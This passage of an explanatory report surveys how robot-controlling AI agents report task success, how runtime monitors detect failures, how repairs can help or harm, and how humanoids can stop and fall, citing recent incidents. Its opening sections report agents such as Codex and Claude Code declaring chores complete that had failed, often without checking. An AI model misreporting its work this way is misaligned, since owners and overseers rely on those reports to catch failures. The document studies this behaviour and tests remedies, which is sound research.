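This explanation fits the judge's results well. The judge only had to compare the final scene with the instruction, while the agent reached that scene after a long series of actions, many of which had worked. Codex made 92% of its false claims without looking again first, and Claude Code made 70% of its false claims that way. They may still have had a picture of the result, because the software sent new images after every reply that moved an arm. But no experiment changed only the agent's history and measured the effect on its reports, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

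Some reports may also be false only by a strict standard. CodeActionBench gives agents the goal but not the exact tolerance, so an agent could reasonably think a can was in the right place when it was slightly too far to one side. RUIBench counts a run as a failure if the agent reaches the goal but breaks a rule on the way. Strict standards could explain some near misses, but not the many cases in VIGIL where agents reported success without making any progress.

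### Remedies that researchers have tried

Chen and colleagues tried alerting agents to failed actions by telling them after each step whether they were too far away to reach an object and whether something had blocked their path. With this feedback, the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed and reported correctly rose by 13 percentage points, and false reports fell by 9.

Other models gained much less. The share of tasks in which Claude Sonnet 4 made false reports fell by 23 percentage points, but its share of correct completions rose by only about 1 point, and it more often ran out of steps without reporting. A household might still prefer no report to a false one, since a missing report gives people a reason to check. GPT-5.4's false reporting rate fell by less than 4 points, and it still made false reports in more than half of all tasks.

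Bai and colleagues added automatic checks after each grasp and placement. The checks matched human labels for 97% of grasps and 80% of placements. When the software reported failed actions to the agent, the share of failed runs that the agent declared complete fell from 87.5% to 81.2%. When the software also retried those actions, the share fell to 75%.

The improvement is smaller than it sounds. With 60 runs in each condition, these percentages correspond to 14 false reports without checks, 13 with checks and 15 with checks and retries. The last percentage is lower only because the agent failed more often, 20 times instead of 16. The retries recovered 2 of 32 failed grasps. A robot also needs to check the whole task, because confirming that the hand has released a glass does not show that the glass is safe on the shelf.

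Such a check could work like the fresh judge, with a separate model comparing the latest images with the instruction before the robot reports success. In the illustration above, a judge as accurate as the one that assessed Claude Code would catch about 23 of the 33 false reports and wrongly reject about 3 of the 60 successes. The owner would then receive 67 "done" messages, and 10 of them (15%) would be false.

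Bai and colleagues used the judge only after the runs had ended, so they did not test whether an agent would fix the problem, give up or make things worse if the judge rejected its claim. A judge also can't detect a failure that the cameras don't show, and the glass may already have broken by the time the judge is used. Catching the slip in time would require monitoring the policy while it runs.

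### From simulated arms to a humanoid at home

None of these experiments used a humanoid, and all the rates of false reports come from simulation. Bai and colleagues also ran 650 trials on a real robot, a single arm fixed at a table. Any conclusion about humanoids in homes is therefore an inference.

The inference is fairly strong for a humanoid that uses a language model to decide when a chore is finished, because the agents' main weakness was judging results, and a different body would not fix that. It is weaker for a robot with a separate model that evaluates progress, like the one in *GigaBrain-0.7*. A robot whose speech model receives no information about what the hands have done could be worse than any of these agents, because they had images or descriptions of the scene.

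These rates can't be assumed to hold in homes. On five tasks that Bai and colleagues ran in both settings, Claude Code's success rate fell from 80% in simulation to 39% on the real arm. If it had also declared 82% of its failures on the real arm complete, about 56% of its "done" messages there would have been false. But those failures may have been easier or harder to recognise, so the true figure could be quite different.

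A manufacturer could measure how often a humanoid reports success after failing by giving it a series of chores, recording its reports and inspecting every result. This would be slow with a reliable robot, because if it failed at one chore in 20, testers would need about 400 chores to collect 20 failures. They could speed this up by including impossible chores, such as putting a glass on a shelf that is already full, and counting how often the robot reports success. They would still need some ordinary failures, because a full shelf is much easier to detect than a glass that stands slightly over the edge.

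## Detecting a failure while it can still be put right

A robot may drop and break a wine glass before it reports that it has put the glass away. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a policy while it acts and raises an alarm when failure looks likely. It has to detect the glass turning in the robot's hand early enough for the robot or a person to save it, without interrupting too many chores that are going well.

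In tests, the better monitors detect most failures. There is much less evidence that they do so in time, or that acting on their alarms does more good than harm.

### Comparing one plan with the next

Many policies plan a short series of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 movements and carries out eight, the remaining eight cover the same moments as the first half of its next plan. These two sets of movements should roughly agree if the robot is on course.

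Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, uses this overlap in a monitor called Sentinel. Comparing one plan with the next would cause false alarms, because there may be several good ways to do a task. By chance, a policy might plan to reach around a jug on the left and then on the right. Sentinel therefore draws many plans each time and measures how much the whole spread has changed. It adds up these changes over the run, so slight but constant jitter eventually triggers an alarm too.

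A robot can also fail while its successive plans agree, for example by stalling in front of the cupboard or smoothly carrying the glass to the wrong shelf. To catch these failures, Sentinel sends a vision-language model the video so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and asks whether the run is failing. In the tests in the table below, the model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced, and it took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia considers this acceptable because a lack of progress is rarely urgent. That is true of a stalled robot, but a robot can also set a glass down over the edge of a shelf in one smooth, second-long movement, and the glass would fall before the model answered.

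| Test | Monitor | Failures detected | Successful runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box (simulation) | Plan comparison | 99% | 6% |
| Closing a box (simulation) | Video model | 77% | 9% |
| Closing a box (simulation) | Both | 100% | 13% |
| Pushing a chair (real robot) | Plan comparison | 80% | 10% |
| Pushing a chair (real robot) | Video model | 90% | 0% |
| Pushing a chair (real robot) | Both | 100% | 10% |

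The two parts catch different failures. In two simulated tasks where robots mostly failed by making no progress, comparing plans alone caught only 44% of failures, while using both parts caught 93%. One of these tasks used Anthropic's Claude as the video model. Because either part can trigger an alarm, the combination also produces more false alarms. The real-robot test had only ten failed runs, and detecting all ten supports a true detection rate of at least 74%.

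The video was essential. When Agia gave the model only a single image from the box-closing task, the model classified every run as a failure, including the successful ones.

### Reading the policy's internal states

A policy's network produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, each time it plans. SAFE, a small classifier that Gu and colleagues presented in 2025, uses these numbers to estimate whether a run will fail. Its developers train it on both successful and failed runs, whereas Sentinel needs only successful ones.

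Park, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that SAFE's training labels every step of a failed run as a failure. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, the classifier learns to treat the correct grasp as a sign of failure. Their method learns which steps of a failed run look least like those in a successful run. It beat the strongest classifier of the older kind by up to 11.7 percentage points in balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged.

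SAFE's performance also depends heavily on the policy it monitors. In simulations reported in *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026), two versions of SAFE reached a balanced accuracy of about 87% on the policy π0 but only 69% and 53% on OpenVLA. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers were testing a competing monitor, so SAFE's developers might have tuned SAFE better.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use activations in a simpler way, and need no failed runs. They assume that the activations contain information about how far the task has got. At time t in a successful run of length T, the share of the run still to come is 1 − t/T. The researchers fit a linear formula, called a probe, that estimates this share from the activations. While the robot works, the monitor compares the probe's estimate with the share that would remain in a successful run of average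 length μ:

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t/μ)

Suppose a robot usually takes 20 seconds to put a glass away. After 15 seconds, a quarter of the run should remain. If the probe's estimate of what remains is 60%, the score is the difference, 0.35. The monitor raises an alarm if the score is above its threshold. A robot that is ahead of schedule never triggers an alarm.

The probe takes about 0.03 milliseconds per reading, compared with 550 milliseconds for Robometer, a large model that estimates progress from video. The table shows the share of failed simulation runs that each monitor had flagged by different points in the run, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. SAFE-LSTM retains information from earlier steps. "Fine-tuned" means the researchers trained Robometer further on runs from these tasks.

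| Monitor | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE-MLP | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE-LSTM | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

Each of these monitors caught less than 40% of the failures by the halfway point. How much that matters depends on when the robot went wrong, since a monitor can't detect an error before there is some sign of it.

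Some of the later detections may also be due to elapsed time. In a different set of simulations, *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) found that a score based only on run length separated failures from successes perfectly, because every failed run continued to the time limit. A progress probe's score also rises automatically in a long run. At one and a half times the average length, the score is 0.5 even if the probe estimates that no work remains. This helps detect a stalled robot, but a simple timer could do the same.

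Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran 120 trials on a real robot arm. They measured how often each monitor scored a moment after a failure higher than a normal moment, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They report an average of 0.78 for the probe, the highest of any monitor they tested. But the unweighted average of the probe's six task scores is only 0.72, compared with 0.76 for another monitor, FAIL-Detect. The published averages may weight the tasks differently.

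The probe did worst on the task of pouring coffee beans. Its score was 0.26, which means it usually rated the failed moments as less suspicious than the normal ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that spilled beans take up too little of the image to change the activations much.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

A monitor produces a score and sounds an alarm when that score exceeds a threshold. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using only successful runs.

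Suppose a robot puts a glass away safely 19 times. For each run, the engineers note the highest score that the monitor reached, then sort the 19 numbers. If they will accept a false alarm in a share α of successful runs, they set the threshold at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

counting from the lowest, where n is the number of runs. For α = 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three highest scores are 0.62, 0.71 and 0.90, the threshold is 0.71.

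This works because a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2 in 20, or 10%.

That 10% is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that the engineers might have collected. With any one set, the true false-alarm rate could easily be anywhere from about 1% to 26%, so a larger set is much safer. Very small sets can't guarantee a low rate. With ten runs and α = 5%, for example, k is 11, which is more than the number of runs. Agia had only ten successful runs to calibrate the chair-pushing monitor, and the lowest rate that ten runs can guarantee is 1 in 11, or about 9%.

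Scores may also rise and fall during a normal run, such as when the hand touches something. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) therefore vary the threshold over time and measure how far each score is above normal for that moment. In their simulations, a monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate raised false alarms in 4.8% of successful runs.

The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change, because a new run is then not equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A darker kitchen or a worn tendon might raise the scores of successful runs too, pushing more of them over the threshold and causing many more false alarms. The guarantee may therefore fail as the robot ages, even if the owner changes nothing. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set a SAFE-style monitor to a 5% false-alarm rate on one set of runs, but the rate was 26.5% on tasks held out from its training.

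Even under constant conditions, the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it. It also doesn't cover what happens after the first alarm, as Liu and colleagues stress in describing CheckVLA, so an owner can't use it to judge whether the robot's attempted repair is safe.

### The last moment when a repair can work

Researchers can reload saved moments from a failed run to measure when a repair stops being possible, but only in a simulated kitchen, not a real one. The repair results from CheckVLA, RESCUE and Backtrack (a recovery method discussed below) come only from simulation.

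Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues define the recoverability horizon as

H = the latest t for which V(t) ≥ τ

where V(t) is the chance of success from moment t with the best of a given set of responses, and τ is the chance that the researchers require. They mostly use τ = 0.5. The chance of success refers to the current attempt and the time left in it.

In one example, a simulated arm holds a block too loosely and drops it where it is hard to reach. The arm keeps trying to pick it up until time runs out. To find the horizon of a run like this, the researchers save the complete state of the scene, the arm and the policy every eight steps. They then resume the run several times from each saved state, with small random disturbances to the arm, and count the successes.

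They start with four restarts per state and increase this to 16 where the result is close. Because a few lucky restarts could make a hopeless state look recoverable, they use a cautious estimate of the success rate, so a state needs about ten successes out of 16 to pass, rather than eight. In one failed run of 220 steps, the state at step 48 is the last to pass and the one at step 56 fails, so they put the horizon at step 48.

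CheckVLA's equivalent is the irreversibility time, the earliest moment after which none of the tested repairs can restore success. For the dropped block, researchers would reload each state, try every repair and look for the point after which they all fail. With the same repairs, the irreversibility time normally comes later than the horizon, because a repair that works one time in ten still counts. Both measures cover only the repairs that the researchers tried, so a block that the arm can't reach may be past both limits even though a person beside the table could pick it up.

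An alarm must also leave time for the robot to respond. CheckVLA counts an alarm as timely only if it comes after something has visibly gone wrong and

alarm time + delay < irreversibility time

where the delay is the time the policy needs to produce new movements. In these simulations it is normally 0.3 seconds. That may be fast enough for a glass turning slowly in the hand, but a falling glass drops 44 centimetres in 0.3 seconds.

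CheckVLA detects trouble by predicting what the cameras should show next if the planned movements work. If a glass slips while the robot continues as though it had a firm grip, the images stop matching the prediction. In runs that the researchers disturbed, for example by pushing an object, 78% of its alarms were timely when the false alarm rate was set at 5%. The figure was 49% for a version that predicted the next images without knowing the planned movements.

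The policy's own confidence was a poor substitute for comparing the images with CheckVLA's prediction. In a quarter of undisturbed runs, the policy showed little uncertainty when it planned, but the images then failed to match the prediction. Those runs accounted for 48% of all the failures.

### Which failures had a recoverable moment

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied their method to 66 failures of the policy OpenVLA-OFT in the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. They compared a scripted recovery with letting the policy continue. In the recovery, the arm stops, lowers and releases whatever it is holding, and backs away, and then the policy tries again.

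| Allowed response | Failures with a recoverable moment | Median horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Continue only | 14 of 66 | Step 44 |
| Scripted recovery only | 33 of 66 | Step 64 |
| Either | 34 of 66 | Step 64 |

If the policy could only continue, 52 of the 66 failures had no recoverable moment, even at the earliest saved state. The policy was unlikely to succeed in those scenes from the start, so a faster alarm would not have helped. Letting go and trying again with the same policy made many of these failures recoverable, but neither response gave the other 32 a better than even chance of success.

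In runs where the policy continued and an object fell, the horizon passed a median of 34 steps before the fall. A person watching the arm would probably have seen nothing wrong at that point.

Alarms often came too late. When the policy could only continue, every monitor in the study raised its alarm after the horizon in more than half of the failures where the comparison was possible. This is weaker evidence against the monitors than it seems, because the horizons passed so early that an alarm at a random moment would also have been late about 73% of the time. The median horizon fell 20% to 29% of the way through the run, and most monitors in Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests had flagged no failures by the quarter mark. Those tests used different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

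### How many false alarms a monitor can afford

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the loss from acting on alarms when the response is simply to stop, reset the scene and start again. They measure every loss in resets and count the time a typical successful run takes as a tenth of a reset.

A failed run needs a reset anyway, so a correct alarm saves only the time that the robot would have wasted before the time limit. Let p be the share of runs that fail, d the share of failures that the monitor catches, T the length of a failed run, t the time of the alarm and c the cost of one step. The average saving per run is then

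p × d × c × (T − t)

A false alarm ruins a run that was going to succeed. It costs a reset and a new attempt, minus the time that the interrupted run still needed. Call this cost K. If the monitor interrupts a share f of the successful runs, the average loss per run is

(1 − p) × f × K

The monitor breaks even when the saving equals the loss, which gives a false-alarm rate of

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × c × (T − t) / K

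OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7% of runs, and each failure lasted 220 steps, equivalent to 0.23 resets. A detector that recognised every failure at the start, with no false alarms, would therefore save about 3.1 resets per 100 runs. Each false alarm wastes the equivalent of about 1.3 resets, so 2.4 false alarms among the 86.3 successful runs, a rate of 2.8%, would cancel the saving.

The limit for this policy is between 2.8% and 3.3%, depending on when the false alarms come. For π0.5, which failed less often, it is between 2.0% and 2.4%. The limits are low because a false alarm wastes an entire reset, while a correct alarm saves only a fraction of one, and successful runs far outnumber failed ones.

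Real monitors have even less room for false alarms. One that raises an alarm when the arm has hardly moved for a while caught 88% of OpenVLA-OFT's failures, but on average only at step 133, when much of the time was gone. It breaks even at a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. A rule that used no sensors and stopped every unfinished run at step 168 led to smaller losses overall.

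The researchers tested 15 combinations of monitor and test conditions and found none that clearly beat never intervening. But when they deliberately made a policy worse, so that it failed in 34% of runs, a SAFE-style monitor did slightly better than never intervening. A monitor that restarts chores may therefore help an unreliable robot more than a reliable one.

### When a missed failure can injure someone

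All of RESCUE's failures ended when time ran out, without damage or injury. The cost model has no term for either, and adding one changes the answer considerably.

Suppose that one failure in 1,000 would injure someone if the robot carried on, and that a household would put up with 10,000 resets to prevent one injury. At three minutes each, that is 500 hours of resets. Every failure then carries an expected harm, M, of ten resets. If the monitor stops a share g of failures before they can hurt anyone, the break-even rate becomes

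f* = p/(1 − p) × [d × c × (T − t) + g × M] / [K + p/(1 − p) × M]

The new term in the denominator is there because each new attempt after a false alarm can also fail and injure someone.

Timing matters even more when someone could get hurt. If the monitor that watches for a motionless arm stopped half of the dangerous failures in time, the break-even rate would rise from 1.0% to about 29%, and the monitor's actual rate of 7.25% would be well worth accepting. If it stopped only 5% in time, the break-even rate would be about 3%, and the household would be better off without the monitor, even though it eventually raises an alarm in 88% of failures.

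As M grows, f* approaches g. A monitor that restarts the chore after each alarm therefore has to stop a larger share of failing runs in time than of successful ones, no matter how severe the injury is. Otherwise its restarts are no better than random, and each one brings the same danger again.

This limit assumes that the robot tries again after an alarm. If it instead leaves the chore to a person, a false alarm takes some of that person's time but doesn't lead to another risky attempt. When the possible injury is serious, even a high rate of false alarms might be acceptable, at least until people get used to the alarms and stop responding. Engineers could also set a lower alarm threshold when the robot is holding a knife or a child is nearby than when it is folding towels.

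The calculation also assumes that stopping is harmless, which is reasonable for an arm bolted to a table but not for a robot on two legs.

### When the repair does harm

Resetting the scene is easy in a simulator, but a home robot has to repair its mistakes from wherever it is. Backtrack, which Landeg and Tambe (2026) describe in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, uses a small classifier, similar to SAFE, to estimate from the policy's activations whether the run will fail. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the arm retraces its recent movements and the unchanged policy tries again from there.

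The idea is that a mistake often leaves the arm in a position that was rare in the policy's training, and going back returns it to a more common one. On LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated multi-step tasks, this helped all three policies tested.

| Policy | Success without Backtrack | Success with Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |
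| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |

The researchers chose Backtrack's settings partly by using the same runs. On runs they had kept separate, the gain for π0.5 was 0.7 percentage points rather than 1.6, but the other two gains held up.

Backtrack retraces the arm's path but does not restore the objects. It cannot undo a spill, and the returning arm can push things further out of place. Backtrack also replays the gripper's commands in reverse, so if the alarm comes just after the robot has let go of a glass at the edge of a shelf, the hand would return and close roughly where the glass stands. Because the return is only approximate, the hand might pick up the glass or knock it off the shelf.

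Landeg and Tambe show why even a rarely harmful repair can make a good robot worse. If a share F of runs would fail and a share S would succeed, and the repair saves a share c of the failures but ruins a share b of the successes, the success rate changes by

cF − bS

On one set of short tasks, π0.5 succeeded 124 times for every failure. A repair that ruined 1% of those successes would lose more successes than it gained, even if it rescued every failure. SmolVLA succeeded only 1.6 times for every failure on LIBERO-Long, so a repair could ruin a larger share of its successes and still raise the overall success rate. As a policy improves, the monitor that decides when to interrupt it has to become more selective.

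Liu and colleagues tested repairs in CheckVLA, which responds to an alarm by replacing the rest of the robot's plan while the robot keeps moving. They restarted from the moment of each alarm and compared the outcome with and without a single repair. The best method saved 16.9% of the runs that would have failed and ruined 2.8% of those that would have succeeded. By Landeg and Tambe's formula, this method helps on balance if at least one alarm in seven is for a real failure. A cruder method, which ignored the old plan when generating the new one, saved 13.2% and ruined 6.8%, so about one alarm in three would have to be real for it to help.

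Although 78% of alarms came in time, the rescue rate was only 16.9%. An alarm counts as timely if any of the tested repairs could still have worked, but the robot has to choose one without knowing which would work. CheckVLA can repair its plan again after later alarms. With all its features on, success in undisturbed runs rose from 61.4% to 68.9%.

### Whether a repair exists

When a robot fails to fix a mistake, it may have chosen the wrong repair, or there may have been nothing it could do. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) separate these cases for software agents, which handle tasks such as changing a phone contract or making a payment. They saved 129 situations in which an agent had just made an error, then labelled each one before testing whether other agents could recover.

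| Label | Meaning | Situations |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | The researchers carried out a permitted fix from that exact situation | 57 |
| Proven impossible | The program's own code shows that no available action can fix it | 15 |
| Unknown | The researchers found neither a fix nor a proof | 57 |

"Unknown" means the researchers didn't find a fix, but one may well exist. Even when a fix has been demonstrated, an agent may not have the information it needs to find it. For 12 of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix, none of the 12 models in the study ever made the correction, even with specific repair instructions. Some agents corrected an error and later undid the correction.

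These labels would also be useful for robots. The 34 OpenVLA-OFT failures with a recoverable moment have a demonstrated repair, at least in simulation. The other 32 belong under "unknown" rather than being called impossible to repair, because the researchers tried only two responses, and a better recovery program or a person might have succeeded.

Engineers will less often be able to prove that a failure is beyond repair in a kitchen than in software, because a kitchen has no code to inspect. A shattered glass is an easy case. For a glass that is turning in the robot's hand, engineers could show that a repair works by staging the slip many times on the real robot and recording how far the glass can turn before tightening the other fingers no longer helps. The result would hold only for that hand and that kind of glass, and they would need to measure it again once a tendon had worn.

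## Stopping a robot that has to balance

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot's simplest response is to stop. An arm bolted to a table can do this safely. Its controller cuts the power, brakes lock the joints, and the arm holds its position until someone arrives. Engineers call this a safe state, meaning a condition in which a robot can stay without endangering anyone.

A humanoid on two legs can't reach a safe state just by switching off. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group at the engineering association IEEE, points out that a humanoid may fall even with every joint braked and unpowered, because a locked pose is generally unstable. Suppose the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor and 10 cm behind the front edge of its feet. Once its joints lock, it will topple if tilted forward by more than about six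 degrees, which a child might do by pulling on its arm.

Stopping is harder for a walking robot, because its body is already moving. To come to rest, it has to put a foot roughly

d = v × √(h/g)

in front of its centre of mass, where v is its speed and, as before, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is gravity. At 1.4 metres a second, with h at 0.9 metres, d is about 42 cm. The robot usually needs at least one more step to get a foot there, so it can't freeze on the spot however fast its computer reacts.

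### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises them for users of its robot arms. In a Category 0 stop, the machine loses power at once. In Category 1, it comes to a controlled stop and then loses power. In Category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power. The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same three categories, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. The table applies them to a humanoid.

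| Stop | Standing | Walking | Lying on the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0: power off at once | Slumps, or may topple if brakes lock its joints | Falls, probably in the direction it was walking | Motors stop driving the limbs; usually the safest choice |
| Category 1: controlled stop, then power off | Safe if it sits or kneels stably first; may fall if it is still upright when the power goes | Takes a step or two, lowers itself, then switches off | Brings its limbs to rest, then switches off |
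| Category 2: controlled stop, power stays on | Keeps balancing, and may step if someone bumps it | Takes a step or two, then stands and balances | Limbs hold still but could move again |

The best choice also depends on what has gone wrong. If a toddler runs in front of a home robot that is working normally, a Category 2 stop is probably best, because the robot can take a last short step and stand still. If a leg motor is overheating, the robot should kneel while it can, because standing still relies on the motor that is about to fail. If its software has started swinging the arms violently, cutting the power may be the least bad option, even though the robot will fall.

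In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans argues that cutting the power to a walking humanoid can be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. He wants safety systems that consider the robot's speed, the floor and the people nearby, and slow or reroute the robot where possible. Bivans has a commercial interest in this, as chief technology officer of the safety supplier FORT Robotics, but he is right that a walking humanoid can fall when its power is cut.

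His remedy is harder to judge, because a system that has to assess the floor and the people nearby can misjudge them, whereas a switch that cuts the power still works when the software is at fault. A cautious design would include both. The robot would normally make a controlled stop, and staff would cut the power only as a last resort, with everyone far enough away for it to fall safely.

Designers can also try to make the fall itself less dangerous. Synapticon's *Humanoid Robot Safety*, a supplier's account of its own product, describes a system that keeps the joints resisting during a fall instead of letting them go limp. Disney researchers trained a robot in simulation by letting it fall thousands of times and rewarding soft landings. They then tripped the real robot with a stick, and it showed no noticeable damage, according to Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to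 stay. And fall down* (2025). This is good evidence that a robot can learn to protect itself, but not that it would avoid landing on a child.

### How hard it falls, and how far away to stand

The energy that a fall releases is

E = m × g × h

where m is the robot's mass and h is now the distance its centre of mass drops. For a 70 kg robot dropping 0.8 metres, this is 70 × 9.81 × 0.8, or about 550 joules. A 20 kg sack of cement would release the same amount if it fell from 2.8 metres. The weight is realistic, since Prather and Keller give averages of 66 kg and 163 cm for current humanoids.

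The floor and the robot's joints would absorb some of the 550 joules, so a person underneath would not take all of it, but a metal elbow can concentrate its share on a very small area. The person would also have little time to get away, because a rigid robot that starts from a lean of two degrees reaches the floor in roughly a second and a half.

Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size walking robot. He worries about its motors as well as its weight. When a humanoid starts to tip, its motors drive its legs hard to restore its balance. If it falls anyway, its stiff legs can swing fast and hit whatever is in the way. Brooks was once too close to Digit, Agility Robotics' humanoid, when it fell, and he hasn't gone near a walking one since.

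Size makes this much worse. A robot twice as tall, wide and deep has eight times the mass, and Brooks concludes that keeping it upright takes eight times the energy. By the formula above, its fall would release 16 times the energy, because its centre of mass also starts twice as high.

Brooks gives no calculation for the 3 metres, but a rough one supports it. If a robot 1.63 metres tall stumbles forward for one second at 1.4 metres a second and then falls full length, its head lands about 3 metres from where the robot started. As an example of how a standard might work, Prather and Keller suggest a zone with a radius equal to the robot's height when it is standing still, extended in the direction of travel when it is moving.

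Makers of lighter robots can reasonably answer that a small machine falls with much less energy. A 35 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 0.6 metres releases about 206 joules, well under half the figure for the larger one. Soft covers help too, but according to Prather and Keller, only 1X and Clone make humanoids without hard shells. Brooks himself has felt quite safe within centimetres of half-size humanoids. However, a light robot can still kick. A 3 kg lower leg moving at 5 metres a second carries about 38 joules, which is much less than a fall releases but enough to injure a child whose face is at foot height.

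In the comments under Brooks's essay, someone apparently from Agility gives a different reply, saying that physically separating robots from workers is already accepted practice in robotics and that 24 months is a conservative estimate for a humanoid that can safely leave its enclosure in an industrial setting. Brooks answers that all future timelines are conservative until they are not.

Enclosures work well in warehouses, but they don't help with home robots, because few kitchens have 3 metres of free space and owners want the robot to hand them things.

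### Beijing: a robot thrashing on the floor

In August 2026, at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, a humanoid lay on its back and thrashed its arms and legs while several engineers tried to hold it down. NDTV (2026) describes this from a video that spread on social media, and RIA Novosti (2026) traces the scene to a video report by the Chinese news portal Cnwest, so the event itself is fairly well established.

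The cause of the malfunction is unconfirmed. NDTV writes that the robot's remote-control connection "reportedly" failed, while Adnkronos' *Robot umanoidi fuori controllo in Cina, i video dei malfunzionamenti* states as fact that the remote stopped working. Neither account names the robot's maker or includes a statement from the maker or the organisers.

If the remote did fail, the robot may have gone on carrying out its last command. Its balance program may also have kept moving the legs to correct a lean, though no leg movement could do so with the robot already on its back. Or the robot may have been trying to get up, which can look much like thrashing. A spectator could not have told these explanations apart.

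The robot seems to have been hard to switch off, which is more worrying than the fall. As the table shows, cutting the power is usually the safest way to stop a robot that is already on the floor, because it can't fall any further. The engineers may have had no stop button within reach, or the only one may have been on the remote that had failed. Either way, they had to put their hands among moving metal limbs to stop it.

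The standard safeguard against a lost link is a heartbeat, a short signal that the remote sends the robot many times a second. If several signals in a row fail to arrive, the robot carries out a preset action. A fixed arm can simply cut its power, but a humanoid needs a different action for each posture. It might finish its step and kneel if it is walking, but switch off at once if it is lying down. It also needs a stop button that doesn't depend on the same link.

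Adnkronos describes another malfunction at the conference, in which a humanoid on a running test went too fast, failed to stop or turn, and crashed into a protective barrier. It fell backwards with sparks coming from its waist. The barrier stopped the robot after its own stopping system had evidently failed.

### Computex: a collapse that may have been deliberate

At the Computex trade fair in Taipei in 2026, a humanoid made by Neura Robotics walked on stage carrying a box of Qualcomm hardware on a tray. A Qualcomm executive took the box and began to talk. Seconds later, the robot collapsed beside him and he jumped out of the way. Staff covered it with cloths and carried it off. The video did not become widely known until the end of July. TechSpot's *Qualcomm's humanoid robot demo went hilariously wrong* (2026) identifies the robot as a 4NE1 Gen 3.5, about 175 cm tall, and describes it as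 folding backwards on itself.

Qualcomm told Tom's Hardware that a brief communication glitch had triggered a fault and a controlled shutdown (*Qualcomm-powered robot collapses spectacularly on stage during company's keynote*, 2026). It said the robot had then carried out a designed "safe-collapse", "lowering itself to its knees to protect the environment around it", and that the safety systems had worked as intended.

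Tom's Hardware instead describes a sudden, noisy collapse that ended in a backbend. Both accounts could be partly true. In a Category 1 stop, the robot might have lowered itself to its knees under control, then lost power and fallen back over its heels because nothing held its torso up. If so, the shutdown began as designed but cut the power before the robot had reached a safe state. Anyone standing close behind it could have been hurt.

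The joint records would show whether the motors resisted the fall. Timing the fall in the video is a cruder test, because an object in free fall drops 0.8 metres in 0.4 seconds and a controlled descent should take noticeably longer. Of those who have commented publicly, Qualcomm is the best placed to know, but it also had an interest in calling the collapse a success. Some viewers thought the stagehands' speed showed that they had expected trouble, but having people ready to remove a heavy prototype is also an ordinary precaution.

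If Qualcomm's account is correct, the audience saw a protective action and took it for a breakdown. The executive was close to the robot and couldn't interpret its behavior either. He had no way to know whether it had finished moving, and one of its hands rose again after it had landed.

Viewers of the Optimus fall in Miami and the H2-X fall in Hangzhou also had to guess the cause from a few seconds of video, with no explanation from either robot's maker.

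### Shaanxi: a dance that did not stop

On 21 March 2026, a humanoid dancing for a crowd in Shaanxi province struck a boy in the face as it spun. NDTV's *Dancing Robot Slaps Child In Face At Public Show In China* (2026) says the robot is believed to be Unitree's 35 kg G1. According to World Journal, staff tried to hold the robot, but it kept dancing for more than ten seconds before someone forced it to shut down. Unitree had not commented a week later, according to Gazeta.ru (2026), citing the website Dexerto.

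NDTV reports that the robot was inside a cordoned-off area, while World Journal says there was no guard rail. Both may be right, since tape or a marked ring can show where the stage ends without keeping a child out.

Many people described the robot as out of control, and World Journal suggests that its arm may have lost precision. The video isn't enough to confirm either claim. The robot may have performed its routine exactly as programmed while a child stood where one of its movements ended. In that case, the fault would lie in how the organisers set up the show, and inspecting the arm would not prevent another accident.

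A similar accident happened the same month at a shopping centre in Linyi, in Shandong province. Yicai's *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？* (2026) reports that staff had put up warning tape and repeatedly told people to keep back, but a boy climbed over it and a robot's leg hit him during a martial arts routine. Someone at the robot rental company said the robots can't stop a performance in time once they have received a command.

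Some delay is reasonable because a robot in the middle of a spinning kick has one foot in the air and would fall if it stopped there. But in most dances both feet return to the floor within a second or two, and designers could let the robot stop at those moments. Balance alone is unlikely to explain ten more seconds of dancing in Shaanxi.

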